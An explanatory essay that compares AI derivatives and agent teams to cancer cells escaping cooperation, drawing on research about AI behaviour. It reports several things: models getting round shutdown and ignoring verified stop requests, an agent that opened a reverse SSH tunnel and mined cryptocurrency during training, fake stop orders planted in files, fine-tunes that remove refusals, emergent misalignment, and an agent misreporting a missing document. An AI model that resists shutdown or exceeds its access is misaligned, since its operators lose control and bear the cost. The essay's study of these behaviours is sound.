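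Experiments in 2025 and 2026 produced widely different results. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, reviewed in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable of 13 models got round a shutdown to continue a set of maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven newer models failed to comply with genuine stop requests in only 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting.

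Thorstad doubts that the high figures show much about a drive to survive. The researchers had told the models to finish a task, and the models had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3. xAI's Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time, but only 2% of the time when a stronger prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Resistance stayed at zero even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, a situation in which a wish to survive should have made them resist.

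This is a good reply to anyone who thinks these models value their own existence, but a weaker one to the worry that they won't stop. Almost any task requires the agent to keep running, so even an agent that cares only about its task has a reason to avoid shutdown. The reasons agents gave in Biyani and colleagues' tests fit this. In up to a quarter of the failures, depending on the setting, the agent put the task first, and others said that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3, told to stop because its budget was almost gone, responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Many agents gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

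Behaviour also depends on whether the model has a permitted way to finish its task. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models routine technical work with a shortcut available, which in some tasks meant disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts taken, so the behaviour is hardly a general property of AI agents.

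The test's second question, which shared rule the agent breaks, is hard to answer because agents also need to ignore false orders. Biyani and colleagues gave their agents a way to check whether a request really came from the operator. Without it, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and that of Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. They then hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. An agent that ignores an order it can't verify may be keeping the rule that only its operator can stop it. That excuse doesn't apply when the agent checked the order, learned that it was genuine and still didn't stop. In recorded sessions with real developers, 1.4% of all responses were failures, and such cases made up 61% of those failures.

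Those agents broke a shared rule, and their operators lost some control over them, but it is much less clear what the agents gained. An agent that ignores an order runs a little longer, and its weights stay unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained slightly more by setting up a separate deployment in Zhang and colleagues' cluster, but its job was to keep the service available.

A lasting gain would have to come through training, as it would for an instance of a closed model. If a developer rewarded agents for finishing tasks without checking whether anyone had told them to stop, the habit of carrying on could spread to the next version, and the answer to the third question would be yes. None of these experiments tested for this effect, because they used finished models and didn't train new ones on the results.

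## Can a derivative abandon the role it was given?

A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body carry the same genes but use different subsets of them. Each cell's subset settles as the cell matures, a process called differentiation. Most mature cells keep their type for life, but they also keep the unused genes, so a change of type remains possible. *Tumor Cell Plasticity in Cancer*, a 2025 review, traces this idea to two experiments. In 1987 researchers turned connective-tissue cells into muscle precursors with a single gene-controlling protein. In 2006 Takahashi and Yamanaka used four such proteins to return adult cells to a state from which they could become almost any type.

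Division of labour, the third foundation, depends on cells taking up a type and staying in it. A mature cell can go backwards (dedifferentiation). In some aggressive melanomas, pigment cells lose MITF, a protein that keeps them specialised, and embryonic genes become active again. An immature cell can also get stuck (blocked differentiation). In acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a fusion of two genes holds young blood cells at a stage where they keep dividing. Doctors treat the disease with retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, which lets the cells finish maturing and stop dividing. A cell can also switch from one mature type to another (transdifferentiation). In Barrett's oesophagus, after long inflammation, column-shaped cells like those of the intestine replace the flat lining of the gullet. The new lining may then develop gland-like tumours, which a flat lining would not normally produce.

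Hanahan's *Hallmarks of Cancer* grouped all three under phenotypic plasticity, and Maley and colleagues count this in favour of their framework. They argue that tumours keep evolving the same hallmarks because each is a form of cheating that benefits the cell, so a foundation of cooperation with no matching hallmark suggests that researchers have overlooked one. Aktipis and colleagues say the standard list of hallmarks had treated a failure to mature as part of ignoring signals to stop dividing.

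Loss of specialised identity and faster growth can happen at different times. In tumours of the pancreas's hormone-producing cells, the cells lose their identity first, while they are still dividing and dying at the old rates, and the faster growth comes later. In melanoma the order can be reversed, because a common mutation speeds up division before the pigment cells lose their identity.

### From text predictor to assistant

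A language model starts as a general text predictor, which will continue a legal judgment as readily as a forum quarrel. Post-training then gives it the role of an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The developer does this by training it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Like a maturing cell, the model takes on a narrower role but keeps many of its earlier abilities.

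All three failures of differentiation have rough counterparts in AI models. A model built on the raw predictor without post-training resembles a cell that never matured. Further training might push a finished assistant back towards the raw predictor, or towards some other character. Only these last two cases involve abandoning a role, because the first model never had one.

Many people train open-weight assistants further to stop them refusing requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest this, and by 9 September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. The search relied on these labels, and one of the search terms was "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that only play fictional characters.

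Sokhansanj then tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 requests, on subjects such as fraud and disinformation. The modified models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. In one category, which included instructions for fraud, compliance was almost zero for the unmodified models and more than 75% for the modified ones. Model size made no consistent difference. GPT-5 judged the answers. Sokhansanj also judged 300 of them by hand, and the two agreed on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of those.

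The gap is far too large to be an accident of the choice of models, but neither average describes a typical model. Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models within each family when choosing the 20. Among the five unmodified models, one that DeepSeek had made by retraining a Qwen model complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. What counts as "unsafe" also varies by jurisdiction. Some of the requests test rules that apply only in China or only in the European Union, so answering one may break a rule in one country and perhaps none in another. Unmodified models complied fairly often with requests that touch on Chinese rules about social stability.

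These models probably didn't go back to being text predictors. Only 3.2% of their answers were errors or nonsense, and the rest still read like an assistant's, though one that takes the user's instructions more literally than its parent did. They seem to have dropped one duty and otherwise kept their role, and their makers wanted this change. If a company trains a general assistant to draft insurance letters, we would say that its new owner has given it a new role, not that the model has abandoned its old one. The same description fits a model whose new owner wants it never to refuse. It has abandoned its role only if the original developer's assignment still binds it, which depends on the licence and the law when the model runs on someone else's computer.

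### Narrow training, broad change

Sometimes a fine-tune loses its role without anyone intending it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley et al. (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans when asked about subjects unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what people want from the system.

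They gave a fuller account in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia (2026), the publisher's regional site, reports that the effect also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It also reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original rarely did, and that about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original's.

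In a control experiment, the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security, and the broad change didn't occur. So learning to write bad code is not enough to produce it. The model seems to pick up something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user in this way, although *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives insight into only some of the mechanisms.

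Later studies found the same effect with training data other than code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 trained on risky financial material. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

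A model made misaligned by narrow training might revert to the raw text predictor or become something else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned models with the predictors they came from. If narrow training just undid post-training, the two should score alike on the same questions. Their averages and spreads usually differed, which counts against simple reversal. But there were signs that their scores rose and fell together, and a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Some questions were also affected far more than others. Switching to a new character therefore seems a better comparison than reversal, though the new character draws on material already in the parent.

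The change is partly reversible. Researchers took an internal direction associated with honesty from the original Llama and pushed the misaligned financial model along it while it ran. Its misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. Its honesty score rose to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, well above the original model's. This is a little like treating leukaemia cells with retinoic acid, which restores part of their role without removing the defect. However, a cell that has matured stays mature, while the model's misaligned behaviour would return once the steering stopped.

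Emergent misalignment is more like a mutation than deliberate modification is, because the fine-tune's owner didn't intend the change and may not notice it. The change could spread if the owner shared the model for its skill at the narrow task. The experiments didn't look for such spread, since researchers made the models to study them.

### Agents that step outside their job

Assigning roles in a team of agents resembles cell differentiation more closely than post-training does. Post-training changes the weights, whereas a cell matures without changing its genes. In many agent teams, every member runs the same weights, and only the written instructions make one a programmer and another a reviewer.

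In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,642 runs by seven frameworks for building teams of LLM agents. The frameworks failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds, with OpenAI's o1 model doing most of the labelling. Disobeying an assigned role made up only 1.5% of the total. The 14 figures add up to 100%, so this is a share of the failures, not of the runs. Needless repetition of steps was ten times as common.

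In one of the rare cases, ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, had a chief product officer agent that sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the last word, without changing the weights, and this helped raise ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%. They conclude that many failures come from how people organise the team, and compare them to the failures of badly structured human organisations. Their diagnosis partly resembles the theory that cancer begins with disorder in a tissue.

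The percentages come from research frameworks running models that are now old, and they leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares the 14 kinds with a longer classification based on problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63% of those problems had no counterpart among the 14.

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) used the same 14 kinds of failure to study teams of agents that a program had designed for one subject and that were then given another. In 100 records of such runs, six kinds of failure related to roles and communication made up 59.1% of the errors. This category is much broader than the one behind Cemri's 1.5%, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. In one case, an agent whose job was to extract legal text tried to calculate the efficiency of an engine.

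To measure how well agents keep to their roles, the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and compared the lists. Their score for an agent is

$$\mathcal{R} = S_{\text{role}} \times (1 - S_{\text{others}})$$

where $S_{\text{role}}$ is the similarity between the agent's output and its job description, and $S_{\text{others}}$ is its average similarity to what the other agents wrote. An agent with values of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.30. If all the agents start to write much the same thing, so that the second value rises to 0.9, the score drops to 0.06.

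A team designed for legal questions kept only 22% of its usual role score when it moved to science questions, but it answered 41.8% of them correctly, slightly more than the 38.9% of a team designed for science. A team designed for detective puzzles kept 82% of its role score on common-sense questions but answered only 19.5% correctly, compared with 72.5% for the team designed for them. Across six sets of questions, the correlation between accuracy and role score stayed between −0.10 and 0.11.

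A weakness in the measure explains some of this, because a physics answer resembles a legal job description less than a legal answer does, even when the agent is trying to do its legal job. But the detective team's result is hard to explain this way, and it suggests that agents can do more harm by keeping to an unsuitable role than by dropping it. Another of the study's experiments also suggests this. Replacing a team's roles with roles designed for a different subject lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, while replacing its lines of communication lowered it by just over one.

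### Who depends on the specialist?

Specialised cells depend on one another. A nerve cell cannot make bile, and if the cells that carry oxygen stopped doing so, every other tissue would die. The models on Hugging Face don't depend on one another in this way, so if one fine-tune stops translating Finnish, the others work as before.

Two derivatives can depend on each other if somebody connects them, for example when a company uses one model to screen what another writes. If further training made the screening model less reliable, the whole service would suffer. The two models divide labour because they belong to one working system, whether or not they share a parent.

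Even agents in a team can depend on each other only superficially. The science results above were possible because each agent is a general model that can attempt the whole task by itself, whatever its assigned role. So and colleagues call this "illusory coordination", meaning that the team gets the answer mostly through the strength of its individual members. Unlike a cell, which gives up abilities when it specialises, an agent keeps all of its abilities when it is given a role.

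In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) made agents depend on one another by giving each one private documents, tools or permissions, so that none could finish the task alone. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using recent systems including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, though their interests agreed in 374 of the scenarios.

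The specialists rarely had the chance to abandon their roles, because the lead agent often didn't consult them. Some lead agents could see a full directory of the others and still contacted nobody. Whether they contacted anyone depended mainly on whether the task named the specialist that held a missing document. One lead agent skipped the rest because they were "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". Another, working on an antitrust case, reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, though an agent it had never contacted had it. The larger the team, the more often the lead agent filed its work before the others had replied.

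This division of labour failed through neglect, and the neglectful agent gained nothing from it. It would be closer to cheating if a lead agent knew about the missing report and denied it to finish sooner. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that the two cases look the same to an outsider without the logs. In the whole collection, no agent went back to a source to check another's factual claim.

In 58 further scenarios the agents had opposing interests, for example when one was buying and the other selling. A seller's agent that hides its lowest price from the buyer is doing its job, but it can still cheat the person it works for. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that instructions such as a price ceiling could get lost or altered when one agent passed work to another.

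Maley and colleagues note that once tumour cells have stopped working for the body, they appear to divide labour again among themselves, which helps the tumour spread. In some mathematical models, a few cells become a kind of germline for the tumour and the others limit their own growth to support them. Agent teams may eventually divide labour in a similar way. The agents inside OpenAI that set up a message board to coordinate attacks were cooperating outside their assigned work, but sharing information falls far short of specialising.

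### Does losing a role help a derivative spread?

A cell that stops making mucus can use the energy to divide, but a model that stops refusing saves no resources, and it couldn't use them to copy itself even if it did. Any advantage has to come from people who prefer the altered model, so the number of downloads is the obvious thing to check.

The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey had about 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding 837 with no figures. One ordinary assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The modified models made up less than 0.5% of the models on Hugging Face, and a handful of accounts received most of their downloads. Commercial hosts mostly avoid them. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 then offered by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

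These figures don't settle the matter, because downloads are a poor measure of lasting copies and a company's flagship model has advantages that a hobbyist's variant lacks. A fair test would compare modified and unmodified derivatives of the same parent, released at about the same time by equally well-known accounts. Sokhansanj's survey wasn't designed to do that. It does show that modified models have found a niche but have come nowhere near displacing the models they came from the way a tumour displaces healthy tissue.

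That niche also doesn't seem to have grown like a tumour. New modified models appeared in waves after the release of major open-weight models, and their numbers grew more slowly in 2025, when fewer notable open-weight models came out. As with Qwen's derivatives in general, people seem mostly to start from the developers' own models rather than from modified ones. One exception is the most compliant model that Sokhansanj tested, a merge that included another of the 20.

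For agents, a program that designs teams comes closer to natural selection, because it tries many arrangements and keeps the best. Such programs score a team largely on its final answers. In the study by So and colleagues, accuracy was almost unrelated to whether agents kept to their roles, so selecting for accuracy would do little to spread or remove role-breaking.

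## Can a derivative take more than its share of resources?

Diffusion can't feed the cells deep inside a large body, so every such body needs a transport system. Aktipis and colleagues describe branching vessels in vertebrates and land plants, internal cavities in other organisms, and tiny channels that pass substances from cell to cell in corals and their relatives. Since all the cells share one supply, whatever a cell takes beyond its needs is lost to the cells downstream. The fourth foundation, resource allocation, depends on cells not taking more than they need.

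A growing tumour has the same supply problem, and usually stalls at a millimetre or two across unless it recruits new blood vessels. The main signal for vessel growth is a protein called VEGF, which cells release when they lack oxygen. Healthy tissue also releases VEGF when a wound heals, but some tumour cells keep releasing it even when they have enough oxygen. Tumours outside mammals can also recruit vessels, and Aktipis and colleagues cite muscle tumours in earthworms that were full of them.

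Many tumours also take more sugar from the blood because they break it down wastefully. A cell that burns a molecule of glucose completely gets about 30 molecules of ATP, the fuel for most of its work. A cell that only ferments the glucose gets two, so it needs roughly fifteen times as much sugar for the same energy, and the rest of the body has to supply it. The tumour benefits because the intermediate products are raw material for the fats, proteins and DNA of new cells.

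Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues built this link between food and growth into a small mathematical model in *Cancer: an emergent property of disturbed resource-rich environments?* (2015). In the model, healthy and cancerous cells share one supply of resources, and each kind has one rate for consuming them and another for turning them into new cells. In a tumour both rates are high, but a computer program can easily consume a lot of resources without any way to turn them into copies of itself.

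### Is there a common pool?

A running model uses processor time, memory and electricity. An agent may also have money to spend, or passwords and keys for paid services. A scheduler and a budget do roughly the job of the blood vessels. The scheduler is a program that decides whose work runs when on shared machines, and the budget caps what each user or agent may spend.

A derivative can take more than its share of resources only when it shares them with others. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes answers three times as long as they need to be. On its owner's computer, it uses about three times the electricity, which the owner pays for, and nobody else gets less. If a company runs the same model on a server with nine others, the long answers delay the other nine, even though the model's weights and behaviour haven't changed.

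*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem among customers of a cloud service, who compete for the memory of the same GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. A customer who hoards capacity makes the others wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several agents drawing on one pool of prepaid credits for an online service. Together they can empty the pool even if each does its own job sensibly. The proposed remedies are monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, which the economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage shared fisheries and pastures well.

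### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-known case of an agent diverting resources is ROME, which a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write software and carry out other long tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper, reports that ROME was practising in sandboxes, closed-off environments where it could use tools and run code, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

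The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed it issuing the commands. In one episode it opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from inside the network to an outside machine, which can let someone outside bypass a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. The developers also report that it used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks didn't require them.

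The firewall alerts alone show only traffic consistent with mining, and despite its headline, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the agent as "attempting" it. The developers do not report how much computing power was lost, how much money was earned, or who would have received the money. Their account is fairly good evidence that the agent started the activity, but poor evidence of its scale.

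ROME looks like a cheater on three of the four questions. The jobs on the training cluster depend on the same machines, so they form a whole of sorts. The GPUs were meant for training, and mining cryptocurrency on them broke that rule. The developers mention higher costs and legal exposure as harms. But there is no sign that ROME left more or longer-lasting copies of itself as a result.

Training itself could have reinforced ROME's mining. Reinforcement learning makes whatever a model did in a successful episode more likely in future. If ROME solved its task and also mined, the reward for the task would have made both more likely. Geneticists call the equivalent hitchhiking, where a useless gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. It is unknown whether this happened. Once the developers understood the problem, they selected against it by writing tasks with similar opportunities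 for unsafe behavior and training the model on safe solutions.

### Groups that share a limited supply

ROME was one agent taking from its developers. Several groups of researchers have asked what happens when agents draw on a supply that they all need. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of a shared fishery, most groups of language-model agents used up the stock. Experiments from 2026 used newer models and varied the conditions:

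| Study | Agents | Harvesting rule | How often the resource lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | 4, for 12 rounds | Each takes up to $30 from a pool of $120; the remainder doubles, up to $120; the pool collapses below $12 | In all 5 runs for five of six models, and in 2 of 5 for OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons* | 4, for 24 rounds | Each requests electricity from a shared reserve, which regrows fastest when half full | Always, when demand did not exceed peak regrowth; in 1 of 30 runs, when demand was 20% higher |
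| Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | 5, for 12 rounds | Each needs 7 fish a round; the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity | With at least one agent left: in 72.5% of runs when fish were plentiful, and in 20% when capacity shrank |

Recent models mostly leave enough behind when there is enough to go round, but mostly don't when resources are scarce, even if a modest sacrifice would be enough. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' harshest condition, the four agents together needed 11 kWh a round from a reserve that could regrow at most 9.17 kWh. Cutting about 0.46 kWh from each agent's nightly demand of 10 kWh would have roughly closed the gap. Instead, the reserve fell below half full, where it regrows more slowly, and was effectively empty by the end of 29 of the 30 runs. Asking the models to reason harder helped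 Gemini a good deal but didn't help the GPT and Grok models.

The agents in each run were copies of one model, so by the biologist's measure they were as closely related as the cells of a body. This did not protect the reserve, because relatedness favours restraint only through natural selection, and these agents were only instructed to keep their own supply going. It is also hard to call their behaviour cheating. Their instructions warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity but set no limit on requests, and all four shared any shortage in proportion to what they had requested.

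In Borah's game, an individual has a clearer reason to take too much. An agent that takes $3 from the pool gets $1, while every $3 left in the pool pays each of the four agents 75 cents. So the taker comes out 25 cents ahead in that round, and the other three each lose 75 cents. Groups of equals mostly resisted taking too much. Borah then made one agent a "king", who chose last and could take everything that remained. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run among equals but in no run with a king.

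The kings did not necessarily profit. When GPT-4o mini played all four agents, the king took about 96% of what the others left, and the pool lasted one round. The four agents earned $42 in total, compared with $1,032, or about $258 each, when they were equals. Even if the king earned all $42, that was less than a sixth of what it would have made by holding back.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running very small, old models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource of limited capacity. At the lowest capacity, the system overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet the most successful kind of agent won 84.2% of the time. In an overloaded round, agents that stayed away gained a point and those that tried to use the resource lost one. Agents using the resource could win only in the other 8.5% of rounds, so the most successful kind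 must have won mostly by staying away, whereas a tumour cell gains by taking more than its share.

The closest parallel to a tumour diverting supply is in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Three agents, A, B and C, queued for one GPU. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C to the front after finishing its own first stage, and it never moved B. When the move was free, A and C tended to alternate, which used all 20 hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4) and left B's job undone. Charging $80 per move mostly ended the alliance between A and C.

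Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, and for B it was. But if the queue had run in order, all three agents would have finished their first stage after 18 hours, with only two cheap hours left. That was too little time for any of them to finish a second stage, and they couldn't afford the higher price. The alliance completed two jobs, and running the queue in order would have completed none. A and C also broke no rule, because the move was part of the game. B lost its share, but it is far from obvious that the group as a whole was worse off.

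Rehm's agents could write their own rules, as short programs that the group voted on. When fish were plentiful, this raised the chance that all the agents avoided starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed five agents, it raised the chance only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often proposed expelling a member but seldom voted for it. One model approved its own expulsion rules 85% of the time when they applied to another agent, and 3% of the time when they applied to itself.

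Agents can also take too little. In experiments reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents left part of a shared service's capacity unused after it recovered, even though they had received correct evidence of the recovery. Agents with the same information choose with the same probabilities, which makes it hard for them to spread themselves across the available capacity.

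### Do the extra resources become copies?

A stripped-down version of Ducasse and colleagues' model shows what is lacking in nearly all of these cases. Let *u* be the amount each member of a lineage takes, *e* the number of new members it makes from each unit, and *m* the rate at which members die or disappear. The lineage then grows at the rate

$$g = e\,u - m$$

A tumour with the invented values *u* = 10, *e* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.1 grows at a rate of 0.1. Doubling its intake, *u*, triples the rate to 0.3. If *e* is zero, the tumour shrinks at the rate *m* however much it takes in.

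In the shared-resource experiments *e* was zero, because the researchers fixed the number of agents at the start. This may explain a difference from biology. Ducasse and colleagues argue that cheaters flourish in disturbed places with plenty of resources, and cite a Japanese ant whose cheaters lay more eggs and do little work, apparently where food is abundant. The AI agents took more than their share when supplies were short. A cheating lineage can turn extra food into offspring, but a fixed group of agents can't multiply, so abundance only removes its reason to compete. The biological rule has exceptions, since some bacteria cooperate more when resources are plentiful.

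Agents seem to waste much of the computing power they take. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, gave AI research agents several simulated GPUs, reserved for each agent until it answered a question. Work that the answer needed used 52% of the GPU time, unneeded work used 22%, and the chips stood idle for the remaining 26%. None of this surplus GPU time was used to make copies of anything. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 kept its GPUs busy 93% of the time and took 19 hours to reach the right answer, when a careful schedule would have taken four. Telling agents to keep every GPU busy increased the share of unneeded work. The researchers picked tasks on which waste persists, so these percentages probably overstate the usual amount.

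*e* could rise above zero in several ways. An agent with spare capacity can start more instances of itself, as some of Zhang and colleagues' agents did. Mining could also raise *e* if the agent controlled the proceeds and spent them on servers to run on, though ROME's developers report nothing of the kind. *e* is most likely to rise through people's choices, because extra computing often improves an AI system's results, and a customer who compares only the results will pick the system that used more.

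Whoever runs a model pays for its electricity, which normally discourages the spread of derivatives that take more than their share. No similar charge limits a tumour cell's use of glucose. The model with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, for example, is very small. This protection disappears when somebody else pays. If a company chooses its coding agents by success rate alone and another department pays for the computing, the company could copy the agent that takes more than its share.

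## Can a derivative damage the environment it shares with others?

The fifth foundation, upkeep of the shared environment, includes maintaining the protein mesh between cells and removing waste. Cells also make the thin membranes beneath the linings of organs and the hard material of cartilage and bone, and they keep the surrounding fluid at a steady acidity and oxygen level. A cell can cheat by no longer doing its share of this work or by breaking down what other cells have built.

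The first kind is hard to see. In animals, a few cell types do most of the building. Fibroblasts make the mesh, chondroblasts the cartilage and osteoblasts the bone. A fibroblast that stops making its part of the mesh saves all the resources that work would use, and the tissue barely weakens because other fibroblasts keep making theirs. Maley and colleagues suggest that such a cell could use those resources to divide. They expect natural selection to favour it in sarcomas, the cancers that develop from these cell types, but they cite no measurements.

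Active damage is easier to document. Tumour cells that ferment sugar release lactic acid, and the acidity can make them detach and spread. It may also make them divide faster. A tumour that upsets the local balance of oxygen and nutrients might monopolise them more easily.

Maley and colleagues suspect that loss of upkeep is a missing hallmark of cancer, and propose looking for it in growths that have not yet become cancerous. But the list of hallmarks may omit it because two existing hallmarks already cover the damage. The acid is a by-product of altered metabolism, and dissolving the mesh is a step in invasion. A tumour whose cells gained by neglecting upkeep alone would be stronger evidence for a separate hallmark.

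AI systems depend on things that many people and models share, as cells depend on the tissue around them. Developers train models on public text, and agents install and build on open-source software.

### Training on the output of earlier models

Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, and developers collect that text to train new models. The new models can then lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse.

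Suppose one in every 100 texts on a subject mentions an unusual fact, and a model trained on them reproduces that proportion, so each text it writes has a 1% chance of mentioning the fact. It writes 100 new texts, and the next model is trained only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If none does, the fact is lost for good, because no later model in the chain has anything to learn it from. If the fact survives, it may by luck appear three times instead of once and so become more common.

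Let *H* be the probability that two texts picked at random differ on some point. If each model learns from *n* texts by the one before, then after *t* generations the average is

$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With *n* = 100, 37% of the variety is left after 100 generations. Geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of variants from a small population. Real models can lose variety faster because people often set them to favour likely words, which removes some rare words each time.

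Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write text to replace those articles, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

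In that chain, each new batch of text replaced the last. Developers have no reason to throw away their old data, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) how much difference keeping it makes. The simplest case is a model that has to estimate only one number, an average. Its estimate from the first batch of data is off by a random amount with variance *s*. The second batch scatters around that wrong estimate and adds an error of its own. If each batch replaces the last, the variance grows to *ts* after *t* generations. If the batches pile up and every model learns from all of them, the newest batch is only 1/*t* of the data, so its error counts for only 1/*t* as much. The variance is then

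$$s\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right)$$

After ten generations this comes to 1.55*s* instead of 10*s*, and it never passes 1.65*s*, even though the original data are by then a tenth of the total and their share keeps shrinking. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression, a method of fitting a line to data, and found similar stability in small language models.

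Work published in 2025 complicated these findings. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues studied developers who can't train on all the accumulated data and instead draw a fixed amount from it each time. The models got worse, but slowly. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, in simple regression models, a small constant share of AI-made data can stop larger training sets from helping. Intuitively, random errors average out but a shared bias doesn't. If 1% of the data are wrong by 10 units in the same direction, the average is off by 0.1 units however much data there is.

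Language models have improved a lot since 2024 even as text from earlier models spread across the web, so a sudden collapse looks unlikely as long as developers keep old data and filter new data. But models could still slowly lose rare knowledge or unusual styles while their test scores improve, and that would be harder to notice.

The damage is somewhat like the acid around a tumour, since later models have to learn from whatever earlier ones released. But it isn't cheating, because publishing AI-written text usually breaks no rule and the drift can happen without benefiting any model. A chatbot doesn't gain copies because the text it leaves behind is a little blander. The damage isn't specific to derivatives either, since popular chatbots can fill the web with text whether or not anyone fine-tunes or merges them. A model's text can also pass its habits on to later models, but that is a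 question about how traits spread.

### The people who check the code

Open-source projects depend on maintainers, often volunteers, who review changes proposed by outsiders, called pull requests, and decide which to accept. Until recently, the effort of writing a plausible pull request limited how many they received. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, argue that AI tools have made contributions much easier to produce and harder to check.

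One study of 294 widely used projects, covering more than two million pull requests and issues, used the earlier trend to forecast what 2025 would have looked like without widespread AI assistance. More pull requests arrived than before, and maintainers accepted a smaller share. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% below the forecast. This method can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025, but maintainers' accounts are consistent with AI being a cause. One described the work as "doing free work for robots", and another wrote that rejecting AI-made changes took longer than writing the code. Some groups within the Python community took a year off from a mentoring scheme because of burnout.

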